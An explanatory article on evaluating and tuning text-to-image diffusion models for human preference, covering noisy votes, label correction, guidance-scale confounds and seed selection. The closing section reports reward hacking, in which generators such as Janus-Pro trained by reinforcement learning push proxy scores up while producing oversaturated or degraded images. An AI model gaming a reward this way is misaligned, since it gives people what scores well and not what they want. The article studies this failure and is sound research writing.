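If raters err one time in five, a true win rate of 65% is measured as about 59% on average. A model that is only as good as its rival still averages 50%, however careless the raters are, though a small study can show a gain by luck. Noisy votes are therefore a reason to collect more votes and to suspect that a real improvement is larger than it looks.

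This holds only if the errors are equally likely in both directions. Suppose raters favour saturated colours and the tuned model produces more of them. They wrongly reject the tuned model's image in 10% of the comparisons it should win, and wrongly choose it in 30% of those it should lose. If the two models are equally good, the tuned model wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of the votes. The average error rate is still 20%, but the bias makes the tuned model appear better than the other. Collecting more votes would narrow the confidence interval around 60% without correcting the bias.

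Whether a liking for saturated colours is a bias or a taste depends on what the test is meant to measure. The 60% reflects a real preference if people would still want those colours after living with the pictures for a week, but not if the colours only catch the eye in a quick comparison.

### Why do so many winners score lower?

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* compared winners and losers in the first version of Pick-a-Pic, which has 511,840 pairs without ties. Nearly half of the winning images had a lower aesthetic score than the loser. About 40% had a lower CLIP score, and a similar share had a lower VQAScore, another measure of how well an image matches its prompt. More than 70% of the winners scored lower on aesthetics, CLIP or both.

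Careful raters would also produce many such pairs, so these figures don't show that the votes are very noisy. If beauty and prompt match were unrelated, and a rater weighed them equally and never made a mistake, the winner would still be worse on one of them in half of all pairs. Raters also care about things that neither score measures, such as whether a hand has five fingers.

The scorers make errors too. If the labels were random and the two scores were unrelated, 75% of the winners would score lower than the losers on at least one, which isn't far from the actual figure. So the two scores barely predict the votes. But PickScore and human guessers predict them better than chance, so the votes must contain information that the aesthetic predictor doesn't capture. That predictor did no better than chance in Kirstain's test.

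The same paper then used the scores to filter the votes before training a reward model. The strictest rule kept only the 101,573 pairs in which the winner scored at least as high as the loser on all three. The reward model trained on these pairs gave too much weight to aesthetics and too little to the prompt. A rule that allowed winners to be much less attractive than losers had the opposite effect, so the paper used a rule in between, which kept 168,539 pairs. These shifts suggest that the filter removed more than mistakes, because removing only mistakes should have made the reward model more accurate without changing the balance between aesthetics and the prompt.

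### When people want different things

If half the raters prefer the tuned model's style 90% of the time and the other half only 30% of the time, the tuned model wins 60% of all comparisons. Ordinary tuning would push everyone's images further towards the style that half the raters dislike.

*When Preferences Diverge* (2025) identifies subjectivity in the labels as a problem that earlier tuning methods had not addressed. Some methods for noisy data could make the problem worse. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *α-DPO*, count both mislabelled pairs and pairs that reflect one individual's preference as noise, and change the loss to be less sensitive to them. That makes sense for a single model that has to suit the average user, but for someone with unusual taste, the pairs that reflect individual preference are the useful part of the data.

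The alternative is to tune for each person. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced PPD, which condenses a few of a user's past choices into a list of numbers and gives it to the generator along with the prompt. After training with a DPO loss, one model can draw the same prompt differently for different people.

Reward models fitted to individual users can also help to measure how much of the disagreement is taste. Pick-a-Pic records an anonymous identifier for each user, so researchers can group the votes by person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 users with the most pairs, and holds back 50 pairs per user for testing. If a model fitted to a user's earlier votes predicts the held-back votes better than a model trained on everyone's, the user has a distinct and stable taste. Random errors could not produce this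 advantage, because they do not repeat. A small advantage would not prove that the remaining disagreement is error, since many users' tastes may be too subtle to learn from a modest number of votes.

### Flipping labels on purpose

The simplest way to measure how much wrong labels hurt tuning is to flip some labels deliberately. At the start of Diffusion-DPO training, flipping 20% of the labels at random should shrink the average update to 60% of its original size, because the flipped pairs cancel the effect of an equal number of unflipped ones. By this reasoning, random errors slow training without changing its direction.

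In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test as part of a study of cheap labels. They started with 5,000 human-labelled pairs from a filtered collection, kept the human labels for 1,250 and replaced the rest. Some runs used labels from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text and agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. For comparison, others used the human labels with 20% flipped at random. The table shows mean PickScore on PartiPrompts.

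| Labels used in training | Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | Diffusion-DPO | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 5,000 human | Diffusion-DPO | 21.88 | 22.84 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 from Qwen | Diffusion-DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 from Qwen | DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 with 20% flipped | Diffusion-DPO | 21.49 | – |
| 1,250 human, 3,750 with 20% flipped | DeDPO | 21.72 | – |

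The flipped labels did more damage than the simple reasoning predicts. Although 80% of the added labels were correct, the model did worse than with the 1,250 human labels alone. One likely reason is that training went through the 5,000 pairs about 26 times (1,000 steps of 128 pairs), long enough for the model to start memorising individual wrong labels. Errors in a small training set can therefore persist instead of averaging out as they do over many votes in a test.

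Random flips also hurt more than Qwen's mistakes at about the same error rate. Qwen's mistakes are probably mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label matters little, while random flips also affect pairs with an obvious winner. But PickScore may favor some of the same image traits as Qwen, in which case its scores would understate the harm from Qwen's mistakes.

### Correcting an AI rater with a few human labels

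DeDPO, the method in the table, uses the human labels to estimate where the AI rater goes wrong. Let $\hat z$ be the AI's label for a pair, $z$ the human's, $n$ the number of pairs with human labels and $N$ the total. The training target is

$$w = \begin{cases}\hat z & \text{without a human label}\\[2pt] \hat z + \dfrac{N}{n}\,(z-\hat z) & \text{with a human label}\end{cases}$$

Here $N/n$ is 4, so one pair in four has a human label. Suppose Qwen always picks the glossy portrait (label 1), while people pick the other image (label 0). Among four such pairs, the one with a human label gets the target 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3, and the other three keep the target 1. The four targets average 0, which matches the human label. When Qwen and the human agree on a pair, the correction is zero.

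DeDPO's correction works on average for any pattern of errors, provided the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, but it cannot correct the humans' own biases. With Qwen's labels, DeDPO matched training on all 5,000 human labels, while plain Diffusion-DPO trained on the same mixture did not.

DeDPO's result with CLIP labels on Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't fit this explanation. CLIP agreed with people on only about half of the pairs, so its labels carried almost no information about their preferences. On SDXL, DeDPO with CLIP labels scored 22.57, the same as with the 1,250 human labels alone, as expected. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, it scored 21.90, almost as high as with Qwen's much better labels. Some of the gain on that model must come from something else, such as the extra images or the way the altered targets change the training.

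The number of human labels hardly mattered in a different dataset, the one used for HPS v2. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 21.61 with either a quarter of the labels or all of them.

Pham and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare images from SDXL models on 200 prompts. For both general preference and visual appeal, it chose the DeDPO model's images in about 57% of cases and those from the model trained on all the human labels in 27% to 31%, though PickScore rated the two models almost equally. People may also prefer the DeDPO images, but an AI judge could favour a model tuned on another AI's labels because the two AIs have similar biases, in which case the apparent gain would come from a systematic error.

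### Keeping only the votes that reward models agree with

*Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats most of Pick-a-Pic as unreliable. Its method, Semi-DPO, first scores both images in each pair with five automatic scorers (PickScore, HPS v2, CLIP, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor). It accepts the human label only if all five give the human's choice the higher score, which leaves 176,999 of 851,293 pairs, or 21%.

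Five independent scorers that each agreed with the voter 73% of the time would also be unanimous on only 21% of pairs, so this result doesn't mean that 79% of the votes are wrong.

Their theoretical argument concerns conflicts between qualities. Take one quality, such as composition, and let $p_a$ be the share of pairs in which the winner is better at it and $p_c$ the share in which it is worse. Each update then helps or harms composition by an amount $\xi$, with

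$$\text{Var}(\xi) \ge p_a\,p_c\,(m_a+m_c)^2$$

where $m_a$ and $m_c$ are the average sizes of the helpful and harmful updates. If both sizes are 1 and 40% of the winners have worse composition, the average progress per pair is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while the standard deviation is at least 0.98. One pair tells the model almost nothing about composition. Over 100 independent pairs, the average would still be 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The bound therefore shows that learning is inefficient, and does not by itself show that it ends in the wrong place. Sometimes giving up composition for something else may be exactly what people want.

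After training on the accepted pairs, Semi-DPO uses the tuned model to relabel the rest. The Diffusion-DPO loss already compares how well the model denoises the two images, so the sign of that comparison gives the new label and its size measures confidence. Semi-DPO labels each pair separately at different noise levels, so one image can win at high noise, where layout matters, and the other at low noise, where detail matters. It ignores labels with low confidence and repeats the cycle twice.

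| Base model and prompts | Measure | Untuned | Diffusion-DPO | Semi-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | PickScore | 20.57 | 20.95 | 21.52 |
| | MPS | 9.64 | 10.14 | 11.03 |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | PickScore | 22.03 | 22.47 | 22.35 |
| | MPS | 11.81 | 12.21 | 12.55 |
| SDXL, PartiPrompts | PickScore | 22.41 | 22.68 | 22.72 |
| | MPS | 11.26 | 11.79 | 11.63 |

MPS, a reward model that rates several qualities, is the fairer measure because it was not used in the filtering. Semi-DPO is clearly ahead of Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where its GenEval score also rose to 47.3%, compared with 43.0% for Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL the results are mixed, and the two methods are almost level on GenEval.

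After the first stage of Semi-DPO, which involves training on only the accepted pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a PickScore of 21.15 and an ImageReward of 0.56. In the ToPO experiments, fine-tuning on the winning images alone gave 21.18 and 0.64 on the same test prompts. Filtering alone therefore did no better than this simple control, so the case for Semi-DPO depends on the relabelling.

*Learning from Noisy Preferences* also varied the committee of scorers. With only CLIP and the aesthetic predictor, neither of which was trained on preference votes, the first-stage model reached an MPS of 10.40 on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, compared with 10.14 for Diffusion-DPO. So the gain doesn't depend on filtering with PickScore and then testing with it. However, the Diffusion-DPO figures come from the released model, so the training settings differed as well as the labels.

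### 512 pairs without any votes

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, tuned generators without preference labels. They started from 25,096 professional photographs and kept the more colourful ones. For each, a program found the most eye-catching region and had an old Stable Diffusion model redraw it, usually badly. The original photograph was treated as the winner and the redrawn copy as the loser. The team then kept the 512 pairs whose photographs had the highest PickScore.

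Training used adapters of rank 4 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and rank 32 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In the first stage, Diffusion-DRO pulled the model towards the photographs and away from its own output. The second stage applied Diffusion-DPO to the 512 pairs. In the table, HPSv3 is a newer relative of HPS v2, and DeQA rates visible damage.

| Base model | Training data | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
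|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| | 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| | 512 photograph pairs | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 22.42 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| | 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 22.70 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| | 512 photograph pairs | 22.80 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

In a study with 18 participants, people also preferred the photograph-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 to both the base model and the version trained on human labels. The preference extended beyond photographic styles. Against the base model, the tuned model won the majority vote on 11 of 15 anime prompts and 11 of 15 concept-art prompts. Against the version trained on human labels, it won on 9 anime prompts and 10 concept-art prompts. These are small numbers, and Chen and colleagues report only the majority verdicts, not how often participants agreed.

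Human judgment entered indirectly. Photographers and visitors to photography sites had selected the pictures, and Chen and colleagues used PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic, to choose the final 512. To test how much this last choice mattered, they dropped all the filters. Without them, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached a PickScore of 20.88 and an HPSv3 score of 6.91. The filters thus account for about 40% of the gain in PickScore and 30% of the gain in HPSv3.

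The good images seem to matter more than the contrast between winner and loser. The first stage alone raised the HPSv3 score from 5.98 to 6.83, while the second stage alone raised it only to 6.11. Other ways of making the losers, such as generating a new image from the photograph's caption, worked about equally well. When Chen and colleagues used popular AI-generated images from Civitai as the winners instead of photographs, the score rose to 8.67.

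The comparison between 512 and 851,000 pairs is partly unfair, because the photograph runs had an extra training stage and different settings. Like the winners-only control for Diffusion-DPO, it still shows that a gain over the base model may come from good images and the training recipe instead of the raters' comparisons, though it doesn't show that votes are useless. To attribute a gain to the votes, a study needs to train a second model on the same images, with the same recipe and number of steps, but with the winner and loser labels shuffled at random. Only the difference between the two tuned models would then measure what the raters' choices added.

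## How the guidance scale can imitate a preference gain

Even when a tuned model's gain comes from the raters' choices, the base model might have achieved it without training. Several sampling settings raise preference scores without changing the weights, including the guidance scale, which exaggerates the prompt's effect on the image. If tuning only makes a model behave like its base at a higher guidance scale, the tuned model will win a comparison at equal settings, even though raising the base model's scale would have produced the same gain.

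### Higher scores without training

*Guidance Matters* (Xie and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect with SDXL and the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse." At a guidance scale of 5.5, the study's usual setting, the image had an HPSv2 score of 31.45. The score rose to 32.23 at a scale of 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, even though the guidance had become strong enough to make the picture worse. Such high scales typically cause oversaturated colour and visible artifacts.

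Raising the guidance scale also raises average scores over many prompts. The table compares the effect of a moderate increase, on 200 DrawBench prompts, with the effect of training SDXL with Diffusion-DPO. The training results come from *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, in which Jiang, Wen and Liu kept the scale at 5.0 and trained on two versions of a preference dataset.

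| Change to SDXL | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale raised from 5.5 to 8.2, no training | +0.5 | +0.13 | +0.14 |
| Diffusion-DPO training, scale unchanged | +0.5 to +0.7 | +0.17 to +0.26 | +0.3 to +0.4 |

The two studies used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but a gain of half a point on HPSv2 is too small to show that training was necessary.

Part of the improvement from guidance is real. On OneIG-Bench, a collection of automatic tests, raising SDXL's guidance scale from 5.5 to 10 increased its score for following the prompt from 0.564 to 0.594 but lowered its score for variety from 0.440 to 0.404. Xie and colleagues used no human raters, so their study does not show at what scale people would begin to dislike the pictures.

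The effect is weaker on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer model. Raising its guidance scale by about 47%, from 4.5 to 6.6, added 0.24 to its HPSv2 score on DrawBench, half the gain from a similar relative increase on SDXL.

### The effective guidance scale

Many proposed sampling methods change the network's prediction at each step in a more complicated way than ordinary guidance does. To find out how much of such a change is just stronger guidance, Xie and colleagues split it into two parts. Let

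$$\Delta = \epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}}$$

be the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. Ordinary guidance starts at $\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}$ and moves $s$ times along $\Delta$. Another method ends at some other prediction $\epsilon^*$, which can be written as

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + s_{\text{eff}}\,\Delta + \epsilon_\perp$$

where $\epsilon_\perp$ is at right angles to $\Delta$. Taking the dot product of both sides with $\Delta$ removes $\epsilon_\perp$ and leaves the effective guidance scale:

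$$s_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\epsilon^* - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

This is also the scale at which ordinary guidance comes closest to the method's prediction.

Suppose an image consists of only two numbers. The network predicts (0.2, 0.1) without the prompt and (0.5, 0.5) with it, so $\Delta$ is (0.3, 0.4) and its squared length is 0.25. A new method with its guidance scale set to 5.5 produces (2.2, 3.6). Subtracting the prediction without the prompt gives (2.0, 3.5). The dot product with $\Delta$ is 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.0, so the effective scale is 2.0 / 0.25 = 8.

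Ordinary guidance at a scale of 8 would give (2.6, 3.3). The method itself contributes the remaining (−0.4, 0.3), which no guidance scale could produce. The difference from the base model at 5.5 includes both the effect of stronger guidance and this remainder, while the difference from the base model at 8 is the remainder alone.

Xie and colleagues compute the effective scale at every step and average the results. The average can hide differences in timing, since a method that guides strongly at the start and weakly at the end can have the same average as one that does the opposite.

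### Eight methods at matched scales

Xie and colleagues tested eight sampling methods on SDXL. Some, such as SAG, PAG and SEG, create a deliberately weakened prediction and push the image away from it. Z-Sampling repeatedly takes a denoising step and partly undoes it at a lower guidance scale. The table shows how often each method's image scored higher on HPSv2 than the base model's, on 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts.

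| Method | Effective scale | Win rate against base at 5.5 | Win rate against base at the effective scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 13.5 | 90% | 74% |
| CFG++ | 8.9 | 82% | 68% |
| SAG | 8.1 | 75% | 59% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 62% | 48% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 61% | 48% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 60% | 56% |
| FreeU | 7.5 | 52% | 42% |
| APG | 15.1 | 20% | 20% |

Xie and colleagues deliberately designed TDG to look like an improvement without being one. It blanks out half of the prompt at random and pushes the image away from the prediction for this damaged prompt. They tuned its settings to win on HPSv2 and gave it a plausible-sounding theory about a larger search space. TDG looks like a modest advance when the base model runs at its usual guidance scale, but the advantage disappears when the base model runs at the matched scale.

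With 100 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. The pattern also holds on a set of 3,200 prompts, where Z-Sampling's win rate fell from 91% to 72% and TDG's from 67% to 47%. Z-Sampling therefore seems to do something that stronger guidance does not, at least on SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it won only 40% of HPSv2 comparisons on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, even against the usual guidance scale.

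APG is designed to prevent the oversaturation that high guidance causes. Its poor result may be due more to HPSv2's bias toward strong colour than to any fault in its pictures.

### Which scores are less affected

The aesthetic predictor is least affected by the bias. Its score depends only on the image, so a closer match to the prompt does not raise it, and it often rated the base model's images lower at the matched scale. Against Z-Sampling, for example, the base model lost 65% of aesthetic comparisons at a guidance scale of 5.5 and 76% at 13.5. But because the predictor doesn't use the prompt, it can't detect whether a model has stopped following the prompt.

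*Guidance Matters* is inconsistent about PickScore. The caption to its plot of scores against guidance lists PickScore and the aesthetic predictor as exceptions to the bias, but the discussion groups PickScore with HPSv2 and ImageReward as strongly affected. The win rates fall between these two descriptions. On Pick-a-Pic prompts with SDXL, matching the guidance scale lowered PickScore win rates by at most 6 points and HPSv2 win rates by up to 16. The largest PickScore drop was 12 points on DrawBench and 16 with the older Stable Diffusion 2.1.

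The problem also affects newer reward models. TDG's win rate on HPSv3 fell from 59% to 49% at the matched scale. On UnifiedReward, the reward model used in some of the Flow-GRPO experiments on FLUX.1-dev, TDG also beat the base model at a guidance scale of 5.5 but not at the matched scale.

Colour seems to be one cause. Xie and colleagues changed only the saturation of 20 real photographs. HPSv2 scores rose significantly with saturation for 14 of them, and ImageReward scores also did so for 14. People like vivid colour, up to a point, and the reward models probably learned this from their votes.

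### Preference tuning as a form of guidance

All eight methods in that study change the sampler without changing the model's weights. None of them is a preference-tuned adapter, so the study's percentages cannot be applied to such adapters. However, there is a mathematical reason to expect some overlap between tuning and guidance.

Sampling with a guidance scale $s$ approximately draws images from a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(c|x)^s$, where $p(c|x)$ is the probability that an image $x$ belongs to the prompt $c$. By Bayes' rule, $p(x|c)$ is proportional to $p(x)\,p(c|x)$, so the guided distribution is proportional to

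$$p(x|c)\; p(c|x)^{\,s-1}$$

The ideal model in the derivation of Diffusion-DPO is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\,e^{r/\beta}$. The two expressions are the same if the reward is

$$r = \beta\,(s-1)\log p(c|x)$$

Guidance therefore acts roughly like tuning with a reward for images whose prompt is easy to infer. Raters and reward models also score images higher when they closely match the prompt, so preference tuning should shift the model's outputs partly in the same direction.

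Some training methods use this connection openly. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) interprets guidance as an offline form of reinforcement learning, which suggests that tuning can learn its effect or replace it. As *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) writes the method, the training target is

$$v^* = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\Delta_r$$

where $\Delta_r$ is a direction towards images with higher rewards. The formula has the same shape as guidance, with the reward in place of the prompt. A DiffusionNFT checkpoint that Bhatnagar tested needs no guidance at all, which halves the cost of an image.

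A model can learn the effect of guidance more directly from stored preference pairs. If the image generated at the higher guidance scale tends to win in Pick-a-Pic, a model trained with Diffusion-DPO will learn to imitate the look of images generated at that scale.

A model can take on the look of guided images even when its training includes no preferences. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) repeatedly trained Stable Diffusion on its own guided images and gave every image the same reward. Low guidance scales led to blur, and high ones led to saturation and sharp geometric artifacts. Both runs broke down after a few hundred epochs. Flow-GRPO is less exposed to this effect because it subtracts the group's average reward, so it pushes the model away from about as many images as it pulls it towards. Fine-tuning a model on its own best images lacks this balance because it only pulls the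 model towards images.

### A tuned model as the guidance signal

Jiang and colleagues turned the connection into a sampling method, preference-guided diffusion (PGD). It runs the base model and a model tuned with Diffusion-DPO side by side and exaggerates the difference between their predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{base}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{tuned}} - \epsilon_{\text{base}})$$

Preference scores rose until the weight $w$ reached about 6, then declined. The tuned model was trained with a learning rate about one twentieth of that in the original Diffusion-DPO experiment, which left its changes small enough that exaggerating them could still raise the scores.

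A single set of weights can produce the same effect. Jiang and colleagues multiplied the difference between the tuned and base weights by 6 and added it to the base weights, which is the same as setting an adapter's strength to 6. On 424 Pick-a-Pic prompts, the resulting model received a higher PickScore than plain SDXL 87% of the time, compared with 72% for the released Diffusion-DPO model.

People also liked the two-model version. For each of 55 prompts, twenty participants saw one image from each of six systems and picked one to three favourites. They picked PGD's image 45.5% of the time, Diffusion-DPO's 29.5% and the base model's 18.9%. Jiang and colleagues warn that people choosing among six pictures tend to pick the one that stands out, which may inflate PGD's lead.

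PGD amplifies what tuning changed, whereas ordinary guidance amplifies what the prompt changes. Jiang and colleagues kept the ordinary scale at 5.0 for every SDXL model and did not test the base model at a higher one, so it is unknown how much the two directions overlap. The projection from *Guidance Matters* could measure the overlap. If the tuning is stored in an adapter, a program can run the same network with the adapter on and off and compute the tuned model's effective scale at each step.

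### Tuned models against a well-guided base

McAllister and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison of adapters. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward that combined PickScore and prompt match, and repeated the whole run at guidance scales of 1, 2 and 4.5, so each tuned model can be compared with the base model at the same scale.

Without guidance (a scale of 1), the base model's pictures were poor and tuning improved them dramatically. At a scale of 4.5, the base model's pictures were already much better, and tuning had "only a limited effect", mainly adding a little more detail in the background. Guidance could therefore have supplied much of the gain that tuning produced at a scale of 1. A paper that compares a tuned model with its base at that scale will greatly overstate the benefit of tuning for someone who normally samples at 4.5.

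Preference tuning and guidance are not interchangeable, however. McAllister and colleagues also compared unguided images from the tuned model with guided images from the base model, matching the two sets on variety. The tuned images had much more detail. The evidence consists of sample pictures and automatic scores, with no panel of raters, but matching on variety is a good control because it prevents either model from improving quality by making all its images alike.

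In Bhatnagar's test, tuning took effect earlier in sampling than guidance did. The adapter had learned from GenEval's object detector, so the test measured whether images were correct, not whether people liked them. On 33 prompts where tuning helped a lot, using the tuned model for the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model for the rest kept 89% of the gain from tuning. Using guidance for only the first 8 steps kept 36% of the gain from guidance. Tuning had mostly changed the layout, which the first steps determine. An adapter tuned for style might behave differently.

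In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), generators tuned with reinforcement learning beat their base models at every guidance scale tested. These generators take an object category as input instead of a written prompt, so the result supports text-to-image tuning only indirectly.

Giving both models the same nominal scale does not always make the comparison fair. If tuning has built extra guidance into the weights, a tuned model set to 4.5 may act like the base model at 7. It is safer to try several scales on the base model and compare the tuned model with the base model at its best scale. That scale should not be chosen by a scorer biased toward high guidance. Human votes avoid this problem. A possible cheaper method is the rule in *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026), which sets the scale so that the guided predictions vary as much as real data do. It recovered the hand-picked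 scales of eleven widely used models without any tuning.

### Lucky seeds

Choosing among seeds can produce a large gain with no change to the model. Suppose two models are identical, but one of them shows the best of $N$ images while the other shows its only image. All $N+1$ images are equally likely to be the best, so the first model wins with probability

$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

Against a single image from the same model, the better of two images wins 67% of the time and the best of four wins 80%. Comparing hand-picked samples from a tuned model with single samples from its base therefore gives almost no evidence that tuning improved the model.

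Bhatnagar measured the effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. According to two automatic judges, a single image was correct for 41% of prompts with the base model and 68% with the tuned model. When a separate vision-language model picked the best of 16 base images, the base model's score rose to 59%. On the four fifths of prompts that did not ask for objects in particular positions, human labellers found these picked images about as accurate as the tuned model's. On position prompts, the tuned model was still 37 points ahead, so the adapter had added something there that a moderate number of extra seeds could not.

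Selection can also happen by accident. Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints on the same 100 prompts, with one image per prompt, and reports the best. If none is better than the base model and their errors are independent, the winner's win rate against the base model will still average about 58%. Retesting the winner with new prompts and seeds removes this advantage.

Comparing the models seed by seed also shows gains and losses separately, whereas an average combines them. Across 32 seeds for each prompt, Bhatnagar found that tuning corrected 52% of the base model's failures and turned 8% of its successes into failures.

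### Steps, resolution and prompt wording

When runs are short, extra sampling steps can also be mistaken for a better model. In a test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, ordinary guidance needed 20 steps to reach the HPSv2 score that TDG reached with 16. Giving one model four more steps than the other would therefore have hidden or created a difference as large as the false gain TDG was designed to produce. Bhatnagar cites earlier work in which searching for good starting noise helped more than adding steps.

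The guidance scale and the number of steps don't always need a joint search. *ProxT2I* (2025), which introduces a text-to-image model with an unusual sampler, reports that the best scale stayed much the same as the number of steps changed. The number of steps used in training an adapter also matters. Flow-GRPO learns from 10-step images, and an adapter trained this way may partly learn to compensate for the flaws of short runs. Its lead over the base model could then be larger at 10 steps than at the 40 steps people would use in practice.

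Reward models built on CLIP, such as PickScore and HPSv2, shrink an image to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring it, which removes fine texture that a person sees at full size. If the tuned model's images are larger than the base model's, raters may prefer them for the extra detail while the scores barely change. McAllister et al. and Bhatnagar avoided this problem by generating every image at 512 by 512 pixels.

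Many image services use a language model to expand short prompts before image generation. "A castle" might become a paragraph about evening light, weathered stone and a wide-angle view. If only the tuned model receives the longer text, the effect of the expansion can be mistaken for an effect of the adapter. Both models should receive the same final text, and a scorer that checks how well an image matches its prompt should use the user's original wording.

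## Reward hacking in Janus-Pro: what each reward teaches a model to exploit

Sampling settings can raise a preference score without any training. Training can also raise the score without improving the pictures, or while making them worse, which is called reward hacking. The damage depends on the reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards and compared what went wrong with each.

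### A proxy and a true objective

A definition of reward hacking needs a proxy reward $\tilde r$, the score that training optimises, and a true reward $r$, which stands for what people want. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They called a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If a model can behave in any way at all, no proxy meets this condition except in trivial cases, such as when the proxy is the true reward on another scale.

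*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to the base model. A proxy reward is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base model's outputs. Optimising that proxy counts as hacking if the true reward ends up lower than it was under the base model.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages over the base model's images, and let $c$ be their correlation. Then

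$$r = c\,\tilde r + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;z$$

where $z$ is the part of true quality that the proxy doesn't capture. With a correlation of 0.5, this is $r = 0.5\,\tilde r + 0.87\,z$. If tuning raises the proxy by 2 and leaves $z$ alone, true quality rises by 1. If $z$ falls by more than 1.15 in the process, the tuned model is worse than the base model despite its higher score.

The formula also suggests why a KL penalty helps. $z$ averages zero over the base model's images, so its average can fall far below zero only if the tuned model's images become very different from the base model's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for the $\chi^2$ divergence, another measure of distance, and in their tests a $\chi^2$ penalty often preserved more of the true reward than a KL penalty did. They tested traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and a language model, but no image generators.

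Many researchers use "reward hacking" more loosely, to also include cases where the score rises while true quality stays flat. Nobody can measure true quality directly, so they look for signs. Liu and colleagues' survey lists artifacts and oversaturated colours that appear late in training while the reward keeps rising. Another sign is that scores on other measures, not used in training, stop improving or fall.

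### Four ways to train Janus-Pro

Janus-Pro is an autoregressive generator that builds an image by predicting discrete codes one at a time, as a language model predicts words. Hong and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version by reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps. One run used HPS v2 as the reward. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector, to check for the requested objects. A third used a multimodal model that judges whether the image matches the prompt, and a fourth combined HPS with the detector. They tracked eight automatic scores throughout training.

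| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Object detection, prompt match | Vivid, oversaturated, with poorer composition |
| Object detector | Object detection | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Plain scenes centred on the objects |
| Prompt match | Prompt match | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Plain scenes centred on the objects |
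| HPS and detector | Moderate gains on both rewards | – | Better grounded, but still saturated and unreal |

The HPS run was the least stable, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (a second prompt-match score) did not rise consistently in any run. PickScore's result in the HPS run is especially informative because both scorers were trained on people's choices between generated images, so a real improvement in general appeal should have raised both scores.

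*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the same split in diffusion models. Human-preference rewards lead to recurring styles and colours, while rewards that a program can check lead to missing or simplified backgrounds. The background damage is usually worse and can begin very early in training. Adding HPS to a GenEval reward brought back richer scenes while keeping the requested objects.

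In all four Janus-Pro runs, the pictures contained malformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call this a universal form of reward hacking, but their measurements provide little evidence that the rewards caused it. On EvalAlign, a benchmark that includes a score for how faithfully objects match reality, the base model scored 0.764 and the four tuned models scored between 0.756 and 0.784. Training seems to have left malformed objects about as common as before. The rewards did not penalize these errors, so the model had no incentive to correct them.

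### Can the rewards see a malformed object?

To test this blind spot, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, with the same prompt for both images in a pair. People had judged one image in each pair free of artifacts and the other to contain them. A scorer received one point for giving the clean image the higher score and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy |
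|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Prompt match | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

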